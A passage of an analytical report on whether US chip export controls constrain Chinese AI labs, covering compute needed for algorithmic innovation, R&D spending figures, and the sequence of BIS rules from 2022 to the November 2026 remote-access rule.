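Other leaders have been less reassuring. On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held a summit in Beijing with speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (Du, 2026) reports that Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, and the other speakers warned that the gap between Chinese models and the best closed American ones was still wide and could grow. Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong two days earlier. The founder of a newly listed company gains little by saying that its American rivals may be extending their lead, so this warning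 deserves more weight than a boast would.

Not all Chinese AI leaders agree with Liang that chips are the main thing missing. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes one who says that Chinese teams are experts at getting the most from few chips but lack the "risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". Tang partly blamed the constant pressure to deliver products. Lambert also came away thinking that Chinese labs are excellent at building what another company has shown to work, but less likely to invent the next kind of model.

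Claims about efficiency need the same caution as complaints about chips. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese start-up 01.AI, once said that a very good infrastructure team might get the work of 2,000 chips out of 1,000 (Air Street Press' *The state of AI China*). Lee had a company to promote, but the figure is believable because it is just below the upper estimate of DeepSeek's gains from its own hardware engineering.

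### Scarce chips and scarce money

In testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, gave capital a larger role than Liang did in 2024. Chan said Chinese labs work on efficiency "largely out of necessity", because they lack both advanced chips and the money that American companies can raise. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. If money is also a limit, lifting the export controls would not by itself give Chinese labs as much computing power as their American rivals.

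Chan was speaking as an analyst, drawing on company announcements, research papers and news reports. Chan argues that distillation can't fully explain Chinese progress, because American researchers recognise genuine innovations in the labs' papers. The papers show that the labs can innovate, but not how much of their progress came from those innovations rather than distillation.

White goes further, arguing that the controls failed in their purpose because they forced labs to find more efficient designs and encouraged a new group of Chinese chip companies. White works for the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and opposes extending restrictions to such software. The labs' staff can't know what they would have done with more chips, though they may sincerely believe that scarcity made them inventive. DeepSeek's parent company was working on efficiency before the first controls.

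Lambert also offers an explanation unrelated to scarcity. Building a good model takes a lot of unglamorous work, and Lambert thinks Chinese researchers are more willing to do it and less inclined to fight for their own ideas. Many are still students. Xu met doctoral students on internships of one or two years with full access to their lab's chips and data, whereas Lambert says that OpenAI and Anthropic offer no internships. Nobody has measured how much these differences contribute to progress. Any effect would come through better data and algorithms, so it may partly explain those gains rather than be a separate source of progress.

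When researchers name chips as their main constraint, they are saying what would help them most now. A lab that owed all its past gains to better data could still name chips, because it might have used up its best ideas for improving the data. So could a lab that had relied on rented chips or on Claude's answers. The complaint therefore can't show whether better data, rented chips or Claude's answers produced the gains.

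Some labs told Xu that they use three of every five chips for research, one for pre-training and one for post-training. Others said that research takes about half. Xu explains that most of them can do very few large training runs, so they test many small ideas first to make sure that each run succeeds. They are relying on better methods, and they use more chips to search for those methods than for pre-training.

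## Whether better data and algorithms themselves need chips

If labs need chips to search for better methods, export controls also slow progress in data and algorithms. But many individual ideas take little compute to test, so the controls may barely slow it.

### Thirty-six innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed 36 pre-training innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier Llama and DeepSeek models. Barnett counted only methods that the developers had used or had cited as an inspiration.

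Barnett then estimated the total number of operations behind each innovation by adding up the training compute of every model in the paper that introduced it. Where possible, he also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips. An innovation can require many chips but few operations. For example, a new way of splitting a model across chips gives mathematically the same result as the old way, so engineers can check it without training a whole model, but they still need many chips to try it on. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, yet the work on one of the nine used chips with the combined speed of about 480 H100s.

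| Innovation | Year | Operations in the original experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (a way to split text into tokens) | 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Removing duplicate lines from web text | 2019 | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling rule | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
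| DeepSeek's latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

By this count, even famous ideas took little compute. Google's researchers trained every model in the Transformer paper on one machine with eight chips. A single H800, at the speed DeepSeek reached with V3, could repeat all of that training in about 32 hours. The published experiments behind all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the compute used to pre-train V3.

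Barnett next asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a hypothetical cap on computing. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, or to the speed of eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of them. Export controls are far less strict than that. Barnett concludes that the controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably already have enough chips for it.

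Most of the innovations that would have survived are old, though. A cap of 10²¹ FLOP, about a month's work for one H800, would have allowed 18 of the 36 but none of the eight from 2024. Excluding the negligible cases, the operations per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware used rose about 2.1-fold. Chip speed per dollar rose only 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and a thousand H100s. The cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 could do that much arithmetic in 17 days, so a lab of that size could still test such innovations, but only about 22 a year, and only if it used the cluster for nothing else.

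Barnett acknowledges that the method leaves out some of the computing. Papers describe the experiments that worked and rarely the failures before them. The catalogue also excludes post-training, whatever closed labs have kept to themselves, and the larger-scale checks that later researchers often have to run on an idea. The totals are therefore a lower limit on the computing that researchers used. They may be more than researchers needed, though, because people with fewer chips would probably have run smaller experiments and given up on bad ideas sooner. None of the 2024 innovations has a hardware figure, so the analysis of chip speed stops in 2023.

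Automation may reduce the computing time needed to search for better algorithms. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes a system that proposes training methods, tests them in small runs and uses only those that pass in full training runs. A complete search takes thousands of chip-hours for a pre-training method and hundreds for a reinforcement learning algorithm, compared with the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train V3.

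### Experiments and final runs

Company accounts give some idea of how much research goes unpublished. MiniMax and Zhipu AI listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their filings disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared that spending with the cost of training the models each company released. They estimated this cost by dividing each model's training compute by the speed of an H800, usually at an assumed 15% to 35% utilisation, and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. In the table, the dollar figures for final runs and for everything else are calculated from Denain and Wu's percentages.

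| Company | Period | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

"Everything else" includes experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. At V3's speed and $2 an hour, the published experiments behind Barnett's 36 innovations would cost about $2.4 million. MiniMax spent about 45 times that in one year on research and development computing other than its final runs. Some of the difference must be failed or unpublished experiments, and some must be work other than the search for new methods, but the accounts don't separate the two.

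OpenAI outspent the Chinese companies by a smaller factor on final training runs than on everything else. It spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs and 41 times as much on the rest. For Zhipu, the figures are 18 and 24. The spending periods don't match, and the true gap may be larger, since Epoch AI projects about $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2025.

These figures measure spending, not operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation. MiniMax's share is also uncertain, because about 40% of the estimated cost of its final runs comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training compute is poorly known. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, close to the other two companies.

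### Where data work uses chips

Data research needs experiments as much as model design does. To find out whether a filter helps, a lab has to train models on the filtered and unfiltered text and compare them. One run of 10²² FLOP, near the top of the range in Apple's experiments on data selection, would take one H800 about 8,100 hours at the speed achieved in training V3. One data method in Barnett's catalogue, finishing a training run on especially good text, took 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP to develop, slightly more than DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design took.

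Rewriting text takes more compute as the corpus grows. If a model of V3's size processed a trillion tokens and generated another trillion, it would use about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, at two operations per active parameter for each token. That is 4.5% of V3's pre-training compute. The share of chip time would be higher, because chips are used less efficiently when generating text than when training. At 10% utilisation, compared with 35% for V3's training, the rewriting would take about 16% as much chip time as pre-training.

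Reinforcement learning has the same problem, since the model must generate every attempt token by token. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of at most 20% for it, and at most 10% in their appendix. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes while training and evaluating Kimi K3. If each hosted one attempt of 20,000 tokens by a model using 100 billion parameters per token, generating the attempts alone would take 2 × 10²³ FLOP. On H800s at 10% utilisation, that is about 575,000 chip-hours, a fifth of the total used to train V3.

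Better data needs chips, but not always the most restricted ones. A lab can split the work of rewriting training data into many jobs that never exchange data with each other, which suits older Nvidia chips or Huawei's. Several Chinese labs already consider Huawei's chips good enough for inference, and rewriting data and generating attempts for reinforcement learning are mostly inference. Export controls on the fastest chips therefore affect this work less than they affect pre-training, though a lab still needs enough slower chips.

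### Who gains from a better method

In Epoch AI's essay on labs with little computing, Anson Ho argues that better methods can't make up for a large shortage of chips. The argument has four steps:

1. A lab with a tenth of its rival's computing must get ten times as much from each operation to draw level.
2. If both labs adopt an improvement and it helps them equally, the gap remains tenfold.
3. The poorer lab can invent improvements, copy them or train on its rival's models.
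4. None of these three is likely to help the poorer lab ten times as much as the richer one.

Ho concludes that the poorer lab probably can't compete at the frontier without more chips, but doesn't rule it out.

The second step is true of the ratio between two labs, but governments also care about when a lab reaches a particular capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of a more efficient method. It lowers the budget needed to reach a given capability, and it lets every lab do more with the budget it has. The largest investor gets each new capability first, and others get it later. An improvement that everyone shares therefore leaves the leader ahead, but it also shortens the wait until a Chinese lab can build a model that finds software flaws, for example.

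Ho notes that a lab with small training runs can take more risks when inventing new methods, because it loses less if an idea fails, while a lab with huge runs may stick to proven recipes. But richer labs can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are around twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Ho also points out that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of computing, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

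That history is weaker evidence about chips than it seems. If one machine was enough for the original Transformer experiments, the invention didn't depend on Google's lead in computing. Ho accepts in a footnote that such ideas may not have needed much computing, but still thinks it significant that rich labs had them. That may have more to do with salaries, or with the kind of people who gather at rich companies, and export controls don't restrict either.

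Copying looks more promising for the poorer lab because it can skip the leader's failed experiments. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design built a system called RoseTTAFold that came fairly close to it. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard competition measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the computing.

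But rich labs also copy methods from poor ones. American labs can probably copy Chinese methods more easily than the reverse, because Chinese labs publish detailed reports and the leading American labs mostly don't. If copying replaced research, followers would also use a much larger share of their computing for final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that prediction, but Zhipu's 12.3% is hardly different from OpenAI's share. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Ho adds a rough comparison from economics, where a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms in its field raise their research spending by 10%. As Ho says, that measures something quite different from computing, but it doesn't suggest a tenfold benefit.

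Training on a rival's outputs is the only one of the three that clearly favours the follower, and Ho guesses that it makes a tenfold gap several times smaller. The leading lab can weaken this advantage by keeping its best models for itself or for selected customers.

Ho adds that the gap could widen even if the ratio of chips stayed the same, because AI systems now do part of the research and they run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. As AI does more of a rival's research, a lab with fewer chips will find it harder to make up the difference with talented people. Chinese engineers can partly avoid this problem as long as they keep their access to Claude, which many of them already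 use.

### Methods that replace chips and methods that need them

How far better methods can replace chips depends on how the two combine. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple formulas. The usual one is

capability = efficiency × training compute

where efficiency stands for the quality of a lab's methods. The alternative describes an extreme case in which methods pay off only at scale:

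capability = min(efficiency, training compute) × training compute

The term "min" means the smaller of the two values, so better methods help only while efficiency is below training compute.

Suppose a follower has 10 units of training compute, a leader has 100, and both always have equally good methods.

| Efficiency | Follower, usual formula | Leader, usual formula | Follower, methods need scale | Leader, methods need scale |
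|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

Under the usual formula, the follower can reach any level of capability without more chips. It reaches 1,000 by raising its efficiency from 10 to 100, and it would match the leader if its methods were ten times as good as the leader's. Under the alternative, the follower stays at 100 until it gets more chips, however good its methods become. The leader keeps improving until it reaches 10,000, so the gap grows from tenfold to a hundredfold.

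Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach and colleagues' work on scale-dependent improvements rules out the usual formula as a description of past progress. That doesn't make the extreme formula right, because in those experiments the Transformer's advantage grew about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. A lab with a tenth of the compute therefore got less benefit from the Transformer, but still a large one.

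Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted seven well-known improvements into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly at a large one. The large-scale improvements gave the biggest gains: 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer, 7- to 11-fold for mixture of experts and roughly 5- to 7-fold for sparse attention. Among those that help at any scale, layer normalisation, which keeps numbers within a stable range, and rotary embeddings, which encode word order, each gave a gain of about 1.7-fold. They conclude that export controls can't stop progress but may limit the most important improvements.

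Their experiments only loosely support this. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and didn't test mixture of experts. Sparse attention made the smaller model half as efficient and the larger one 0.96 times as efficient, so it did less harm in the larger model but did not help at either size. Three methods classed as scale-free together gave a 3.5-fold gain in the smaller model but only a 1.8-fold gain in the larger one. A scale-free gain should be about the same at both sizes, though two sizes are too few to show a trend.

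Algorithmic improvements that need large scale don't automatically exclude Chinese labs; it depends on how much compute they need. Sanderson and colleagues say that mixture of experts does best above about 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek trained V3 with more than 30 times that much, and sparse attention and mixture of experts are now two of its best-known techniques. But an improvement that helped only at, say, 10²⁶ FLOP would exclude Chinese labs, because a few American companies can reach that scale and Chinese labs mostly can't. A lab limited to small runs might not notice such an improvement, because it would look useless in the lab's own tests.

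*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether more researchers can replace missing chips, using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources from 2014 to 2024. It estimates the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly companies shift from people to chips as chips get cheaper relative to wages. A value above 1 means one can largely replace the other, and a value of 0 means adding one doesn't help without more of the other.

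Measuring research computing in operations gave an elasticity of substitution between people and chips of 2.58, which suggests they are good substitutes. Measuring it in experiments close to the size of a company's largest models gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from 0. The estimates conflict because the price of an operation fell while models grew so fast that a near-full-size experiment became more expensive.

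Neither estimate is very reliable. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab always used a third as much computing for research as for training. But Wu and Denain later estimated that several times as much computing goes to other research and development as to final training runs. Because the assumed ratio is fixed, the number of near-full-size experiments never changes in Whitfill and Wu's data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

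Their way of counting experiments is still useful:

experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x is the number of small tests that use as much compute as one full-size run, provided that the small tests predict the full-size result. If a lab can learn what it needs from tests at a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000. Because the formula divides by the lab's own training compute, a lab whose models take a tenth of the compute needs only a tenth of the research compute to run as many tests. If all the spending outside final runs went to experiments, OpenAI could run about nine full-size tests for each final run, Zhipu seven and MiniMax three. Zhipu is close to OpenAI on that measure, but much further behind in its ability to test what would work in a model of OpenAI's size.

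### Whether scarcity breeds invention

Some researchers think the chip shortage helps. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at the Beijing summit in January 2026 that rich labs sometimes seem to waste chips on training things that turn out to be useless, according to ChinaTalk's translation. Lin said a poor lab has to design its algorithms and computing systems together, while a very rich one has little reason to. Qwen's smallest early model, with 1.8 billion parameters, began as a test bed because the team lacked the resources to run every experiment at 7 billion.

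Some economic theory supports this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many methods that work well at large scale because they expected computing to keep growing. If computing stayed scarce, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs do to some extent. If so, the follower's ceiling of 100 in the table isn't fixed. Barnett likewise expects strict limits on computing to change what researchers invent.

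Barnett's catalogue shows that groups with few chips can invent useful things. Seven of the 36 innovations came from academic groups, and the one behind FlashAttention used hardware about as fast as two and a half H100s. But most of the innovations came from companies outside China. Six came from Chinese companies, including five from DeepSeek after the first export controls. Barnett thinks this overstates the Chinese share because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design and latent attention are the usual examples of invention under scarcity, but they were among the five innovations in the catalogue that took the most computing power to develop, so a lab with very few chips couldn't have developed them in the same way.

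As the speakers in Beijing described it, scarcity leads to more efficient versions of known ideas more than to new ones. Lin said that American labs have 10 to 100 times as much computing and put a huge amount of it into the next generation of methods, while Alibaba uses most of its computing to meet delivery commitments. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said that Chinese teams readily improve on a proven approach with few chips but are much less willing to take on problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. Their accounts are evidence against Ho's suggestion that poorer labs take more risks.

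## What followed when chip rules changed

If a shortage of chips holds Chinese labs back, stricter chip rules should eventually slow them down and looser rules should speed them up. The United States has changed its rules often enough since 2022 for researchers to look for this pattern. Each change is a rough natural experiment because it alters the labs' supply of chips independently of their own choices. But the experiments are poor, since Chinese companies could often stock up in advance and had other ways to get chips.

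### October 2022 and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip rules. It rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains as a measure of how many operations a chip can do per second. The exact formula is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

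An H800 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, which are half as long but processed twice as fast.

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The figures below come from Nvidia's specifications.

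| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Licence required since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | Free until April 2025, resumed from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

The rule should have hurt pre-training most, because a large training run needs many fast chips that exchange data constantly. But a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded the limits on both computing speed and link speed, so Nvidia could keep selling in China by slowing the links between chips. The H800, released in 2023, does arithmetic three times as fast as the A100 that the rule had just blocked. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that BIS put too much weight on link speed and underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers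 of weaker chips.

The rule's effect on releases is impossible to measure. Epoch AI's record of the lag between American and Chinese models starts in 2023, after the rule, so there is no earlier lag to compare it with. Some companies also had large stocks of older chips. DeepSeek's parent company, for example, had bought more than 10,000 A100s.

### October 2023 and the H20

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the limits. As Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) explains, a chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, whatever its link speed. It also needed one if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP per square millimetre of chip) was at least 5.92. The density limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips. BIS would normally refuse these licences, so H800 sales ended.

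Nvidia then designed the H20, a large chip with a TPP of about 2,400. It does arithmetic less than a sixth as fast as the H800. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in 54 days. At the same utilisation, the same number of H20s would have needed almost a year. But the H20 has fast memory, so it's much better at generating text, which depends more on memory speed. The 2023 rule therefore restricted pre-training far more than it restricted generating synthetic data or attempting reinforcement learning tasks.

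Companies continued to ship chips to China legally. By January 2025, they had shipped over a million chips designed for the Chinese market, including H20s and similar products from AMD and Intel, according to SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*. If all of them had been H20s, they would have had the combined arithmetic speed of about 150,000 H800s.

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, well over a year after the rule ended sales of the H800 chips it had used to train them. These releases are weak evidence of whether the rule worked, because they show what a lab could do with those chips. A March 2025 CSIS paper, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), makes a similar point about stockpiles. It adds that DeepSeek reportedly trained its May 2024 model on A100s bought before the first controls, although DeepSeek's report on that model describes an H800 cluster.

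In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and blacklisted more Chinese companies. These rules should have hurt China's chip production, but Welch and Schneider (2024) suggest in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* that Chinese stockpiling may have made them partly obsolete before they were published.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

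The Trump administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, which stopped sales, and agreed in July to let them resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to do this to get China to restart shipments of rare-earth materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

The ban should have affected inference and reinforcement learning most. Releases continued without an obvious break, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 and a strong Qwen3 model from Alibaba both came out in July. But these labs had probably secured the chips for those models before April, and a three-month interruption is too short to show much about the ban's effect. SemiAnalysis reports one delay that year, to DeepSeek's next major model, and attributes it to the company's use of Huawei chips. That is some evidence that replacing Nvidia chips causes delays, even when substitutes are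 available.

The reversal didn't simply restore the old supply. According to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, Beijing banned American chips to promote Chinese ones, and Washington then loosened its limits further.

The largest relaxation so far concerns the H200, which is as fast at arithmetic as the H800 and has the full link speed. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calls it the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China. Officials have reviewed applications case by case since 15 January, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect. The conditions in the Federal Register include screening by the buyer to prevent unauthorised remote access. Total shipments of a chip to China also can't exceed half the number that customers in the United States have received.

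CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, estimates what this cap allows. It assumes that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85% of them to American customers, so China could buy

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

IFP (2026), another American think tank, puts the total for all eligible chips at up to a million, which would have about four times the computing power of the chips China could make in 2026.

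These numbers cover permitted sales, which did not quickly lead to deliveries. By the end of May 2026, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none had received any because Beijing had not approved the purchases (investingLive's *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows* (2026)). Legally imported H200s therefore probably contributed little to Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in mid-July.

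### Smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips

The effect of each rule depends on how many chips reach Chinese labs by other means. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* gives an early estimate of about 40,000 to 50,000 smuggled chips. The latest estimate, from SemiAnalysis, is that 1.5 gigawatts of chips ended up in China. That would be 750,000 to 1 million chips if each uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, say the estimate excludes chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules.

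Part of the evidence is public. Nanos and colleagues point out that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. Much of this gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that goes to China through Malaysia appears only in China's count. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips.

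Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 220,000 chips, far fewer than their total estimate. The rest of the estimate depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells, so outsiders can't check it. Jing Yang, a reporter for The Information, describes a $7.5 billion gap in the record of where chips went, which suggests there were further intermediaries (Leong, 2026, *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*).

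Even the 220,000 chips would be enough for about a hundred clusters the size of the one that trained V3. But nobody has published how many of the chips went to AI labs, or how many work together in large clusters.

Renting chips abroad, unlike smuggling, was mostly legal until November 2026. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. A data centre could therefore serve customers in countries to which the chips themselves could not be shipped, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. That is more chips than DeepSeek used for V3, and each is considerably faster.

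The total amount of computing that Chinese companies rent abroad is uncertain. SemiAnalysis counted about 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity under construction in Malaysia in early 2025, but that figure covers all customers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Malaysian data centres had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies, and adds that the US government had largely chosen this arrangement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting the "path of least resistance" around the chip controls.

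Domestic production is smaller, if IFP is right. IFP's comparison with a million H200s implies that China can make the equivalent of about 250,000 in 2026. Chinese chips are also harder to use for training, so the figure overstates how well they can replace Nvidia's in a large pre-training run. But they give China a minimum supply that American rules on finished chips can't remove.

### Overseas subsidiaries in May 2026

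On 31 May 2026, BIS announced that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries, even those outside China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that this requirement dates from 17 November 2023, though news reports described the announcement as a new escalation.

The confusion came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, which moved the requirement for subsidiaries to another part of the regulations. That May, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule, and exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the guidance resolved this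 uncertainty.

The guidance should have affected Chinese companies that bought chips for their own data centres abroad. It didn't affect those that rented chips from foreign owners, and it let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had. Chinese labs kept releasing models through the summer, including GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3 in July. With rented and existing chips still available, these releases would be expected even if the guidance stopped every new purchase.

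### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The November rule restricts the renting of computing power from data centres outside the United States. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to such a data centre if it knows the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company that is based in China or has its ultimate parent there. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator also needs a licence.

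"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Morrison Foerster notes that the rule counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one. At the utilisation achieved in training DeepSeek-V3, 760 H200s would take about 146 days to repeat that model's pre-training. The rule therefore allows enough computing for experiments and small models but not for frontier training runs, which use far more than V3 did.

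BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule's strictness in practice depends on decisions officials have yet to make. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. A separate provision requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers in restricted countries, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

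According to the official text, the data-centre provision took effect on 19 November, the day the government published it. From then on, suppliers needed a licence to send more chips to a data centre providing significant computing to Chinese companies. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) incorrectly said the rule would take effect in 90 days.

The 90 days apply only to data centres that were already providing such services. They have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". So in early December, a Chinese lab could still legally use a large cluster it had been renting before the rule, but the owner could not expand it without a licence.

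Companies reacted before the deadline. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that existing orders could not be delivered. Banks reportedly suspended loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. This figure doesn't show how much computing Chinese labs have lost.

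SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training to China and run more inference abroad. If they do, the rule will put the most pressure on the scarce Nvidia chips already in China, because Chinese-made substitutes are weakest for training. More money may not help much, since Jing Yang says DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more than they can spend on the computing available to them.

### The delays of late 2026

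A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported the clearest signs yet that restrictions were slowing particular Chinese models. Its account, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by the 26th, according to two of these people. The model has about 3 trillion parameters. One of the two people said better safeguards against distillation at American companies were partly responsible for the delay. Z.ai still hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new chip rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

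We can't learn much about the chip rule from GLM-5.5's delay, because Z.ai missed its schedule within days of the rule taking effect and still had 90 days to use any clusters it was already renting. The delay also isn't strong evidence about distillation. The link comes from one anonymous person, who said the safeguards were only part of the cause. GLM-5.5 is about four times as large as Z.ai's previous models, and a jump of that size can cause delays by itself. Still, if the person is right, distillation mattered enough to Z.ai that losing some of it disrupted the schedule of its most important model.

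Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. The people who shared this forecast may have wanted to influence the debate over the rule, but it suggests that Moonshot does much of its work on chips outside China.

Kimi K3 was about five months behind the American frontier at launch. If the frontier moves steadily and Moonshot releases a model equally close to it every six months, Moonshot's lag would grow from five months to eleven before each new release and average eight. With a year between releases, the lag would grow to seventeen months and average eleven, three months more. The difference could be larger, because with less computing new models might not launch as close to the frontier as K3 did.

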